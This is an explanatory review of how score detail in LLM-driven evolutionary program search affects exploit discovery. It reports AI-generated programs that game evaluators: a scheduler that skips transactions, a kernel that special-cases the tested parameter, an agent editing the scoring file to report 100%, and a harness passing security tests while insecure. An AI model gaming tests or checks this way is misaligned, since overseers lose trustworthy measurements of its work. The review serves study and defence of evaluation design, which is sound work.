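# How Score Detail Affects Exploit Discovery in Evolutionary Program Search

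## What is evolutionary program search, and what counts as an exploit?

Evolutionary program search improves computer programs by trial and selection. A language model, called the *proposer*, writes a candidate program. The *evaluator*, which is usually code but occasionally another model, runs the candidate and returns a score. The search keeps the better programs, and the proposer builds on them in its next attempts. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems of this kind, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), announced in December 2023, and AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. Researchers now use these and related open-source systems on problems ranging from pure mathematics to scheduling jobs in data centres.

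The evaluator is the search's only source of information about what its designers want. If it rewards something slightly different, the search may find an exploit, which is a program that scores higher without being any better. Designers also choose how detailed the score is. It can be an exact number, a rank, a rounded value, or just pass or fail, and this choice could change how fast the search finds exploits compared with real improvements.

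### One round of the loop

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule of thumb, called best fit, puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least room. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used FunSearch to look for a better rule. They supplied a fixed skeleton that does the packing, best fit as the starting rule, and an evaluator. The proposer could rewrite only the rule, a short function that gives each bin a priority based on the item's size and the space left in each bin. The skeleton then puts the item into the bin with the highest priority.

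FunSearch stores its programs in separate groups, called islands, so that one early high-scoring program cannot take over all of them. In each round, it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. It labels the lower-scoring program v0 and the higher-scoring one v1, pastes both into a prompt, and adds the header of an empty function called v2. The language model then writes the body of v2.

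Next the evaluator runs the new rule on a set of training lists. If the packing is valid, it returns the number of bins used as a negative number, because the search maximises the score. If the packing is invalid, it returns None instead of a score. FunSearch combines the results from the different lists, for instance by averaging them, and stores the program in the island its parents came from. It discards programs that crash, run out of time or produce invalid output, then starts the next round. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

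The bin-packing search found a real improvement over best fit. On the largest-instance set of a standard benchmark, which played no part in the search, the new rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit. Several of the evolved rules put an item into the tightest bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill.

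AlphaEvolve keeps this loop but loosens most of its limits. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), it edits whole code files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It can also optimize several scores at once, uses stronger models and much richer prompts, and needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch used.

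### Where the score acts

The score in this loop influences both which stored programs become parents and what the proposer's prompt contains. A designer can use a different version of the score for each purpose. FunSearch draws parents with a probability that depends on their exact scores, but its prompt shows only how the two programs rank. AlphaEvolve's prompts usually include the numerical scores.

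*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) roughly reverses FunSearch's arrangement in a search for faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The search keeps one current program and replaces it only when a new one scores strictly higher, so selection uses only a yes or no from each comparison. But the prompt includes the speed on every test configuration, how close that speed came to the hardware's limit, and whether the output was correct.

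Calling a search "coarse" or "detailed" therefore means little without naming the channel. Gallego's proposers had many numbers to tune against, even though selection used one bit. Any overfitting in those runs is evidence about one-bit selection with a detailed prompt, not about searches that receive only one bit.

### Four forms of feedback

*Score detail*, or granularity, is the number of different outcomes that the feedback can distinguish. Suppose that five packing programs use 212, 209, 208, 203 and 160 bins on the same lists, and that best fit uses 210. The same five results look like this in each form:

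| Program | Exact score | Rank | Binned score (nearest 10) | Pass/fail (fewer than 210 bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −212 | 5th | −210 | fail |
| B | −209 | 4th | −210 | pass |
| C | −208 | 3rd | −210 | pass |
| D | −203 | 2nd | −200 | pass |
| E | −160 | 1st | −160 | pass |

The *exact score* is the unrounded number that the evaluator computes. A *rank* is a program's place when programs are ordered by score. Ranks still distinguish all five programs, but they omit the distances between scores, so E's lead of 43 bins over D looks the same as C's lead of one bin over B. A program's rank also depends on the other programs in the population, so a new program moves every lower-scoring program down one place, even though their code hasn't changed.

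A *binned score* is a score rounded to one of a fixed number of levels. Here A, B and C all have a binned score of −210. They form a *plateau*, a set of different programs with the same score, so selection cannot favor C over A.

A *pass/fail signal* has only two values, and the threshold determines which programs it can tell apart. With a threshold of 210 bins, B, C, D and E get the same result; with a threshold of 205, only D and E pass. The threshold can also move. Gallego's loop tests whether a program beats the best one so far, so if B, C, D and E arrived in that order after A, each would pass. This kind of one-bit signal lets a search improve by a single bin at a time, a change that rounding to the nearest ten would hide, so a signal with fewer possible values does not always give less guidance.

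Real evaluators often mix the forms. FunSearch's bin-packing evaluator is pass/fail on validity and exact on everything that passes.

### Two kinds of exploit

An *exploit* is a program whose score rises without the intended quality rising. Programs D and E could both be exploits, of different kinds.

Suppose the proposer may rewrite the whole packing routine, and the validity check confirms that no bin overflows but never confirms that every item is in a bin. Program E simply leaves the biggest items out. It will use fewer bins on any list anyone gives it. This is an *evaluator-defect exploit*: it works because the evaluator checks the wrong thing, whatever test cases it draws. (FunSearch's real set-up closes this particular hole, since the skeleton places every item and the proposer cannot touch the skeleton.)

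Suppose the evaluator uses the same twenty lists in every round. Program D packs every item, but it contains a branch that identifies each list from its first few items and applies a placement worked out for that list. On any other list, it uses best fit. This is *test-case overfitting*, which means tuning a program to the particular cases the evaluator measures, so that the gain vanishes on new ones. It is often less obvious than in D. For example, a constant adjusted until it happens to suit those twenty lists has the same effect but leaves no suspicious branch in the code.

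D and E have to be detected in different ways. A *held-out test*, an evaluation on cases the search never received feedback on, exposes D. It doesn't expose E if the same evaluator does the scoring, because E will score just as well on the new lists. To detect E, someone has to notice what the evaluator doesn't check.

Actual searches have produced programs much like both of these. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods on a benchmark for scheduling database transactions. The validity check didn't test whether a schedule contained all 100 transactions in a workload, and one winning program scheduled only one of them and scored about four times the best earlier result. In Gallego's experiments, a model working on a cryptographic routine wrote a fast path for the one parameter value that every test used. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the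 original on the tests but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration. No one had prompted the models to game the tests, but a program can count as an exploit without such a prompt.

Some cases are hard to classify as either overfitting or a defective evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile an *n* × *n* grid that works for every *n*, but they scored the programs only on perfect squares. One resulting program was optimal on perfect squares and erratic on other values. It would have passed a held-out test on new perfect squares but might have failed one on *n* = 50. The classification therefore depends on which cases count as "new". The prompt asked for all *n*, so the evaluator drew its cases from too narrow a range.

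A program can also fail a held-out test without being an exploit. Gallego examined sixteen speedups that did not carry over to held-out configurations and judged two of them benign, because the held-out configuration already ran too close to the hardware's limit to be made faster.

A rising score is thus weak evidence about what a search has found. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026), which collected traces of 121 runs, points out that the same best score can reflect a new algorithmic idea, a retuning of an old one, a recombination of things the model already knew, or overfitting to the evaluator. Retuning is harder to classify than the others. It is a modest but real improvement if the new constants hold up on fresh cases, and an exploit if they do not.

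### Three meanings of "discovery rate"

The *exploit discovery rate* is how soon or how often a search produces an exploit, and there are at least three places to measure it. The transaction scheduler shows how much the rate can differ between them. A companion paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), replayed 600 logged runs of 200 rounds each and re-executed leading programs to check whether they performed the task.

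In the search that produced the headline scheduling result, the exploit appeared early among the proposals, and further computation did not improve the score.

In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. The proposer had found the exploit, and selection then filled the population with copies of it.

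One can also ask whether the exploit survives as the final answer. This happened in only 3 of 120 scheduling runs, but those three spoiled the comparison because the researchers kept the best result from each method's 40 runs. One method's apparent advantage over plain repeated sampling was 5.06 to 1 before the audit and 1.02 to 1 after it. On another task, PRISM, which involves a scheduler for language-model servers, the top program failed a check on completed requests in 22 of 120 runs. Some of these programs answered only about 2% of requests. The researchers applied the check before comparing methods, so none of the failing programs reached the published comparison.

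A change in score detail may affect these three numbers differently. Coarse selection cannot prevent the proposer from writing an exploit on its first attempt. It could still slow the exploit's spread, because E has no advantage over B as a parent under the table's pass/fail scores. But if the designers return to exact scores to pick the final winner, a single copy of E is enough to win.

How fast a search looks also depends on whether time is measured in proposals or in tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Oved and colleagues found that one proposal used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task. Detailed feedback makes a prompt longer, so a search that uses it could look fast per proposal but slow per token.

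### The question

Does coarser feedback slow exploits more than it slows genuine improvement?

Coarse feedback is useful against exploits only if it slows their discovery more than it slows the discovery of real improvements. An evaluator that gave every program the same score would give neither an advantage. Coarse feedback also has a known drawback. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who built FunSearch, write that it works best with a "rich" score that quantifies improvement, rather than a binary one. It is uncertain whether coarse feedback has any benefit that offsets this drawback.

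It is unclear whether a coarser score would reduce exploits. Subtle overfitting builds up through small gains on the test cases, and a rounded score would hide many of them. But real progress often comes in small steps too, like the one-bin difference between B and C. A program like E clears almost any threshold in one jump, so rounding would do little to hide its gain. Coarse feedback should therefore do more against test-case overfitting than against evaluator defects, but this is a guess from a toy example.

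No published experiment appears to have varied the score detail in such a search and counted the exploits directly. In one case that comes close, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that guess a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had access to the answer. The programs soon found phrasings that made the model reveal the function. The researchers then restricted its replies to "yes" or "no", which seemed to work better, although the model often answered wrongly and its replies became noisy for complicated functions. This restriction limited what the evolved programs could learn from the model while they ran, not the scores that the search used to choose among them.

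## How often do these searches find exploits?

How often these searches find exploits depends mostly on what the evaluator doesn't check. Oved and colleagues used the same proposer and search methods on five tasks, yet the share of runs that ended on an exploit ranged from zero on two tasks to 18% on another. Gallego found that 30% of apparent speedups in GPU kernels did not carry over to settings the search had never tried.

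These percentages estimate the rates of different kinds of exploit, and each study's check would have missed most of what the other caught. Oved and colleagues checked whether each winning program did the whole task, which catches evaluator-defect exploits, while Gallego ran the winners on held-out configurations, which catches test-case overfitting.

### Programs that skip the task

The 600 runs that Oved and colleagues replayed cover five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each combination of task and method. Each task therefore had 120 runs and 24,000 proposals. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote the proposals. The methods were OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, and two related methods, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adapt parts of their own search strategy as they run.

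Three of the tasks come from computer systems: transaction scheduling, the PRISM server scheduler, and Cloudcast, in which a program plans how to broadcast data between cloud regions at the lowest transfer cost. The other two are geometry problems. One is to pack circles into a square. The other, the Heilbronn problem, is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

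The table gives the results of the researchers' checks on each run's highest-scoring program.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that understates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
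| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

(Cloudcast has 113 runs because seven of its winning programs would not run again.)

The scheduling exploit works by leaving out transactions. The task is to order a batch of database transactions so that they conflict as little as possible. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who ran their own searches on a version of this task, note in *Let the Barbarians In* that maximising throughput amounts to minimising the schedule's total time. That holds only if the schedule includes every transaction. One AdaEvolve program placed 3 of the 300 transactions, finished almost at once and scored 21,277, about five times the baseline of independently sampled programs. After the audit, the best remaining score was about 4,400.

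Cheng and colleagues argue that systems problems suit automated search partly because correctness is easy to verify. One of their examples is checking that a load balancer has scheduled every task it received. Such a check is easy, as they say, but the scheduling evaluator lacked one.

The Cloudcast pricing fault is harder to spot. Each program submits a plan that includes data about the network links it uses, and the simulator calculates the bill from that data instead of from the real network. A program can therefore deliver everything it should and still be billed a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning it gives the same false price, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one. One such program was the best of EvoX's 40 runs, and removing it cut EvoX's advantage over independent sampling from 8% to 5%. The plans that sent no data never led their groups, and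 removing them changed almost nothing.

Most of the exploits were on PRISM. Its logs recorded how many requests each program completed, so the PRISM fault was the only one that could be found without re-running a program. The searches found no exploits on the two geometry evaluators, which validate the output themselves (the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside the triangle).

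The rows total 29 exploits in 593 runs, or about 5%, but this average isn't very useful because 22 of the 29 come from one task. Even a low rate per run matters when a result is chosen as the best of 40 runs. At 2.5% per run, the rate for transaction scheduling, about 64% of sets of 40 runs would include an exploit.

The proposer might matter too. Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the scheduling exploit did not appear: all 118 winning programs they checked placed every transaction. This is weak evidence that Gemini is less prone to it. If the two models were equally likely to end on the exploit, all three cases would still fall on gpt-5-mini's side about one time in eight. Gemini also found the other kind of hole, since three of its Cloudcast winners misreported their price. (A further replication, with Claude Haiku 4.5, covered only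 the two geometry tasks, whose evaluators left no known hole to find.)

A more serious limit on these figures is that Oved and colleagues checked whether programs did the whole task, but not whether the gains of those that did would hold on new workloads. A scheduler that placed all 300 transactions would count as clean even if it performed well only on those 300. The table therefore gives a lower bound on exploits of all kinds and does not measure the rate of overfitting.

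### Speedups that do not carry over

Gallego's audit fills part of that gap. It covers 22 kernel tasks in two suites, one from scientific computing and one from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up a starting kernel in runs of only 10 to 15 proposals. The search timed every proposal on a few configurations (usually three), such as different problem sizes. After each search, Gallego timed the final kernel on one configuration that the search had never run.

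Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, meaning a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the configurations the search used. Sixteen of those wins failed on the held-out configuration. Some kernels gave wrong answers there, some were slower than the starting one, and some were at most marginally faster.

The commonest cause, in nine of the sixteen, was tuning for the identity of the tested configuration. The previous section's cryptographic kernel, with its fast path for a single parameter value, shows how this looks in code. The routine is called sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs, and the parameter is a degree, *d*. In outline, the winning kernel does this:

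```
if (d == 2) {
    // three multiplications, written out by hand
} else {
    // general loop for any other degree
}
```

The specification required a kernel that works for any degree *d* and prohibited fixing the value in advance. Opus 4.7's kernel complied by reading *d* at run time, but it then branched on the value, with a fast path for *d* = 2 that appeared in the fourth proposal. Every test had *d* = 2, which Opus called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. The held-out configuration had *d* = 3, so it took the other branch, which no one had any reason to improve.

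Such a branch is easy to search for, but another of the nine has no branch. Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a small lookup table, which made the kernel 2.10 times as fast when each thread used the routine three times. The held-out mode uses it fifteen times per thread, so the tables no longer fit in the processor's registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed. Its answers were still correct, and someone reading the code for signs of cheating would have found none.

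Two more failures were errors in code that the search never ran. In a task with two number systems, Gemini wrote a path for each, but the tests used only one. The untested path contained a constant of about nine billion that was off by 5. The kernel was 36.5 times as fast in the search but gave wrong answers afterwards. GPT-5.5 wrote the same constant correctly, and its kernel was 46 times as fast in the search and 27 times as fast on the held-out configuration. More precise speed scores could not have revealed Gemini's error, because no test ran the line that contained it.

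In three cases, the program relied on statistical properties of the test data. One cryptographic task sorts points into buckets, and Gemini's winning program relied on the points being spread evenly, as they were in the tests. On held-out data where about 38% of the points went to a single bucket, its speedup fell from 6.87 times to 1.02 times.

The remaining two failures were benign, because hardware limits rather than gaming kept the gains from carrying over to the held-out inputs. Gemini's faster number-theoretic transform gained 40% on small inputs, but the held-out input was large enough that memory bandwidth limited both the new kernel and the old one. Opus's wave simulation gained 26%, but on the held-out grid both versions already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit.

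Gallego's fourth kind of failure is not among the sixteen because the programs passed. The specifications of three tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels contained a branch written for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure. Four of nine winners had such a branch with the disclosure, and none did without it. On a lattice-cryptography task, removing the disclosure cut GPT-5.5's held-out speed from 2.31 times the starting kernel's to 0.68 times. But on the hashing tasks, kernels written without the disclosure carried over just as successfully, so the special branch had been unnecessary.

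Of the 53 wins, 14 (26%) were exploits, not counting the benign cases. Adding the four that passed by naming the held-out configuration gives 18, or 34%. The grades are somewhat uncertain. A language model assigned them, the authors reviewed them, and a second model that graded the cases blind agreed on 15 of 21. The second model judged two of the three statistical cases to be measurement noise, and excluding those two lowers the count of 14 to 12, or 23%. The pass mark was also generous, since Opus's kernel for the bucket task still counted as a success after its speedup fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times.

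About a quarter to a third of these wins involved tuning to the tests. This estimate is very uncertain because Gallego ran each pairing of task and model only once, on a single chip. Three repeat runs suggest that luck partly determines which exploit a search finds. In the sumcheck repeat, the new kernel was again slower than the starting one on the held-out configuration, by almost the same margin, but this time Opus had tuned the arithmetic for the tested number system and left *d* alone. The repeat of a second task produced no win, and the repeat of a third reproduced its genuine speedup.

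These results also show how little searching overfitting requires: it appeared within 15 proposals. (Gallego also proves bounds on how far this kind of feedback can inflate a score, which a later section covers.)

### A perfect score for insecure code

Both audits deal with fairly small programs. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved a larger one, the harness around a coding agent, which includes its prompts, tools and control code. They scored each harness on whether the code it produced passed functional tests and whether that code withstood a known attack. The search used 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark built from real C and C++ projects. Before evolution, the agent's code was both functional and secure on 46.7% of the tasks.

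One variant of the search scored 100% on both functionality and security. Yu and colleagues then examined what the winning harness had done and found that its code passed the attack tests but was not secure.

The variant with the perfect score differed in two ways from an otherwise identical search that reached 66.7%. Its proposer saw the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness whose functional pass rate did not fall. Yu and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the acceptance rule, because it relied on scores from the same tasks the proposer was optimising for. But that rule gave no credit for security, so it seems at least as likely that the proposer learned to pass the attack tests from the error output. No run changed only one of these factors, so their effects can't be separated. Yu and colleagues also report no held-out score for this variant, and one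 run can't show how often such searches find exploits.

The comparison with an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more informative because it includes held-out results. That system raised the security pass rate from 56.7% to 76.7% on the search tasks. Its rate was 66.7% on 30 held-out tasks with familiar kinds of bug and 46.7% on 30 more with unfamiliar kinds, both the same as without evolution. The lack of improvement can be traced to some of the evolved harnesses. One, for example, assumed that every task contained an out-of-bounds read in text-decoding code and directed every repair toward it. This is test-case overfitting at the level of a whole agent, but each set had only 30 tasks, so the 20-point gain amounts to six tasks.

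### What the program is allowed to change

These rates may depend on how much of the system a candidate program can edit, as well as on score detail. Yu and colleagues tested the extreme case by removing the container that isolates each evaluation and the step that restores protected files. The agent immediately targeted the file that computes the score, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Neither exact nor rounded scores would prevent this, because the agent can write any score.

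Drawing on experiments across ten systems tasks, Cheng and colleagues mainly advise restricting edits to prevent this kind of gaming. The same reasoning applies to less blatant cases. A search that rewrites a whole file can alter input handling, bookkeeping and reporting along with the algorithm, and the evaluator may not check any of these. For example, Cloudcast's pricing fault would not arise if programs could submit only routes and the simulator looked up the prices, because programs would have no prices to misreport.

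The same point helps explain why the two audits found such different exploits. Gallego's cryptographic kernels run inside a host program that fixes how many threads start and requires each one to compute exactly one output, which the evaluator compares with a reference. A kernel that skipped 99% of its work would score zero, so the exploits that remained were mostly cases of overfitting. In the scheduling task, programs could skip work and still score well, and some searches found programs that did.

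However, restricting edits does not prevent every exploit. The run with the perfect security score had all of its protections in place and never edited the grader. Gallego's models never edited the evaluator either, but wrote ordinary kernels that happened to do well on the test.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard, and the evidence on them conflicts. Cheng and colleagues say that, in their experience, specific, well-structured prompts were crucial for preventing programs from gaming the evaluator. Gallego's sumcheck specification was also specific, but Opus followed its wording while defeating its purpose. Clear prompts may prevent exploits that come from misunderstanding a task but do much less to prevent those that come from optimising for a score, though neither work tests this.

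### What the rates cannot show

Every search described here gave detailed information to its proposer or its selection rule. Oved and colleagues used evaluators that return a full numerical score. Gallego's loop pairs one-bit selection with detailed prompts. Yu and colleagues used pass rates over 30 tasks and showed the proposer error messages and crash traces. None of them repeated their search with a coarser score, so these rates don't show whether detail raises or lowers the number of exploits.

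Searches with one-bit selection failed 30% of the time and those with exact scores about 5%, but comparing the audits also can't establish that coarse selection raises the failure rate. The audits differ in their tasks, models, search lengths and definitions of failure, and any one of these could account for the gap.

An experiment on score detail would need many more runs on a task where exploits are rare. If a coarser score halved the frequency of the scheduling exploit, from 2.5% of runs to 1.25%, researchers would need about 1,800 runs with each kind of score to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the token usage that Oved and colleagues logged, this comes to roughly 25 billion tokens. On PRISM, where exploits are seven times as common, detecting the same halving would take about 220 runs with each kind of score and under 2 billion tokens.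 Researchers measuring the effect of score detail therefore have good reason to pick a task with a high exploit rate, or to plant a shortcut in one.

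## Which discoveries need a graded score?

A discovery needs a graded score when it takes several edits and the search has to score the unfinished versions as progress. A pass/fail score is usually enough for a discovery that takes a single edit, because it only has to register the finished change. Coarse feedback therefore slows whichever discovery takes more edits, which may be a genuine improvement or an exploit.

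### Credit for unfinished work

Suppose three edits to a packing rule would cut the number of bins from 210 to 208, then 205, then 201. An exact score rewards each edit. If the score records only whether the rule uses fewer than 203 bins, the first two edits fail just as the unedited rule did, so the search doesn't favor them over the original. This is the problem of *sparse-reward credit assignment*, the difficulty of telling which earlier steps helped earn a reward that comes only at the end.

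Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions, and its algorithms can pass credit for a late reward back to the steps that led to it. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGAR* that evolutionary program search lacks this mechanism. Nothing connects a parent's score to what its descendants later achieve, so a useful edit gets credit only if the program containing it survives. An exact score doesn't identify which line of code earned the points either, but it can keep a half-finished program in the population.

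*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) gives an example from a search that evolves agents to write computer-checkable proofs in the Lean language. Agents that split a theorem into smaller lemmas kept appearing, but selection usually removed them, while agents with compact routines for repairing failed proofs survived. The paper attributes this to the pass/fail reward, which gives no credit for the structure of a proof. No parallel search used a graded reward, so this explanation is an interpretation of one lineage.

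*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) compared rewarding simpler functions along the way with rewarding only the hardest one. In the experiment, small self-copying programs mutated at random and earned processing time by computing logic functions. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings, and the starting program was at least a dozen or so mutations away from it. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler functions were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though the EQU-only populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million).

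EQU could evolve without some of the intermediate rewards. When Lenski and colleagues removed one or two of the simpler rewards, 34% of populations evolved EQU, compared with 46% when all were present, and chance could explain the difference. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on the mutation just before it, which had made the program worse. Exact scores penalise such a mutation, whereas a rounded score might hide the loss and let the program survive.

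### Counting the proposals

A simple model shows how much harder a discovery can be to reach without a graded score. In this model, a discovery needs *m* edits in a fixed order, and each proposal makes the next edit with probability *p*.

If the evaluator scores every step and the search keeps it, each step takes 1/*p* proposals on average and the whole discovery takes *m*/*p*. If only the finished program earns a score and the search discards everything else, one proposal must make all *m* edits at once, which has probability *p*ᵐ and takes 1/*p*ᵐ proposals on average.

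A binned score falls between these cases. If each bin spans *s* steps, a proposal must make *s* edits at once to reach the next level, which takes 1/*p*ˢ proposals on average. There are *m*/*s* levels, so the whole search takes an average of (*m*/*s*)/*p*ˢ proposals. With six edits and *p* = 0.1, scoring every step takes 60 proposals on average. Bins of two steps raise that to 300, bins of three steps to 2,000, and a pass/fail signal to a million.

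### A race between an improvement and an exploit

Suppose a genuine improvement needs three edits, each with a 1 in 10 chance per proposal, and an exploit needs one edit with a 1 in 300 chance. On average, the improvement takes 30 proposals with graded scores and 1,000 with pass/fail scores, while the exploit takes 300 with either.

With graded scores, the chance that the next genuine edit arrives before the exploit is 0.1/(0.1 + 1/300), or about 0.968. This has to happen three times in a row for the improvement to come first, and 0.968³ is about 0.91, so the exploit comes first about 9% of the time. With pass/fail scores, the improvement has to arrive in one step, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 300 for the exploit, so the exploit comes first 77% of the time.

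Swapping the two paths reverses the result. If the exploit needs the three edits and the improvement needs the single unlikely one, the exploit comes first in 91% of races with graded scores and 23% with pass/fail. The table also includes an intermediate case, a binned score that changes with the second and third edits but not the first.

| Score | Average proposals for the three-edit path | Exploit first, if it needs one edit | Exploit first, if it needs three edits |
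|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit registers | 30 | 9% | 91% |
| Second and third edits register | 110 | 27% | 73% |
| Only the finished program registers | 1,000 | 77% | 23% |

With a coarser score, the one-edit exploit is found first more often because the genuine improvement takes longer to find, not because the exploit becomes easier to find. In a run of 200 proposals, assuming that neither discovery interferes with the other, the exploit turns up 49% of the time under either kind of score. The genuine improvement turns up in nearly every graded run but in only 18% of pass/fail runs. Score detail therefore has a large effect on the share of successful runs that are exploits, but none on the number of exploits per proposal.

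In the model, the number of scored steps needed to reach an exploit also matters more than the kind of exploit. This corrects the earlier guess from the toy packing example that coarse feedback should work better against test-case overfitting than against evaluator defects. Overfitting by tuning a constant takes many small gains, but a single proposal can add a branch like the one in Gallego's sumcheck kernel. The scheduling exploit, an evaluator defect, also took few steps, which fits the remark by Oved and colleagues that the search found it early and cheaply.

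Other evaluator defects may take many small steps to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues mention evaluators that had to approximate a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, by testing it at separate points. A program could pass such a test with a function that dips below zero between the points, then gradually deepen the dip, scoring slightly better each time. Rounding the scores would hide many of those gains.

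### An exploit made by deleting one slice

A search for ways to save memory in language models produced an exploit with about as short a path as possible. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a *KV cache*, which can grow very large. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to look for rules that decide which tokens' entries to keep. A rule gives each token a score and then returns the positions of the *k* highest-scoring tokens. The relevant line, before and after the exploit, was:

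```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # the k best tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # every token
```

The function `argpartition` moves the *k* best tokens to the end of the list, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those. Without the slice, the program returns every token and compresses nothing. The evaluator measured how well the model then performed on long-prompt tasks but didn't check how many tokens the program had kept.

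In two of four runs of 500 proposals each, the best program had lost the slice. Both programs scored 95.6 in the final test, which required discarding 88% of the cache, while the model scored 95.7 with no compression. With the slice restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. Finding the exploit twice in at most 2,000 proposals suggests a chance of at least about 1 in 1,000 per proposal, so the figure of 1 in 300 in the race is plausible.

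These searches used graded scores and still found the exploit. A coarser score would not have hidden the exploit, which clears any pass mark that a good compression rule could. Reaching a good rule legitimately would have taken many steps. The best rule that Poudel and colleagues found by other means scored 84.6 in the same test, and it combines three signals that none of the four runs found. Each run kept reweighting the kinds of signal it had started with.

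A later run of 1,500 proposals shows a limit of the race model. By proposal 1,073 the search had found a genuine rule that scored 90.7 at slightly milder compression. At proposal 1,264 a program without the slice scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best. The genuine rule had won the race, but that helps only if the search stops there or someone saves the program. Poudel and colleagues retrieved the earlier program and reported it.

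They fixed this by adding another pass/fail check. The evaluator now compares the number of tokens kept with the number allowed and rejects a program as invalid if they differ, whatever its score. This check blocked the exploit because it tested the right property, which a more detailed measure of task performance would not have done.

### When one proposal can make several edits

In the model, the three edits must be found in order. If they can be found in any order, the first success comes sooner because any of the three counts, and the graded search takes about 18 proposals instead of 30. This barely changes the comparison with pass/fail scoring.

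A more doubtful assumption is that the edits are independent, so that the chance of making three together is only *p*³. This suits random mutation, but a language model writes whole functions, and if it comes up with the right algorithm, it will probably write all the parts at once. A good model may therefore need only one step to make a discovery that would take random mutation dozens.

Results from Oved and colleagues suggest that this happens often. With tokens matched and the exploits removed, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolutionary search led by 23% to 28%. They attribute the difference to the task, saying that editing a good program keeps improving it on Heilbronn, while a fresh attempt does almost as well on the other four tasks.

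If the search can reach a near-best program without building on earlier ones, a coarse score should hinder it little. Heilbronn looks like the only task where a coarse score would hinder the search a lot, and its evaluator had no known exploit. So none of the five tasks combined a genuine solution that takes many steps to reach with an exploit that takes few, which is where the model predicts that coarse scores do the most harm.

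### When the search keeps ties

The figure of 1,000 proposals also holds only if the search discards every partial step. Gallego's loop does, because it accepts only strict improvements. Other searches keep programs with equal scores, so a lineage can pick up useful edits by chance while its score stays the same.

If the search always continues from its newest tied program, how much this helps depends on how often later proposals undo a useful edit. When a proposal is as likely to undo the last useful edit as to add the next one, the three-edit improvement takes 60 proposals on average under a pass/fail score, and the search finds the one-edit exploit first 17% of the time. When undoing is five times as likely as adding, the improvement takes 380 proposals on average, and the exploit comes first 56% of the time. Both results are better for the improvement than losing every partial step, but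 worse than using a graded score.

Mathematicians have studied this kind of drift in simpler searches. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, analyse an algorithm that keeps one string of *n* bits, flips bits at random, and accepts any result that scores at least as well. If every string but one gets the same score, the expected time to find that one grows roughly as 2ⁿ, even though the algorithm accepts ties. When a plateau surrounds the best solution, *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus* (2018) proves that the expected time is approximately the plateau's size times the wait for a suitably small mutation.

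Doerr and Kelley also cover a case much like binning. The score counts how many consecutive blocks of bits, starting from the left, are all ones, so a partly finished block earns nothing. Their formula implies that blocks of five bits take about 3 times as long as scoring each bit separately, blocks of ten about 23 times as long, and blocks of twenty about 5,600 times. With ties accepted, then, light rounding slows the search modestly but heavy rounding makes it impractically slow, at least for random bit flips.

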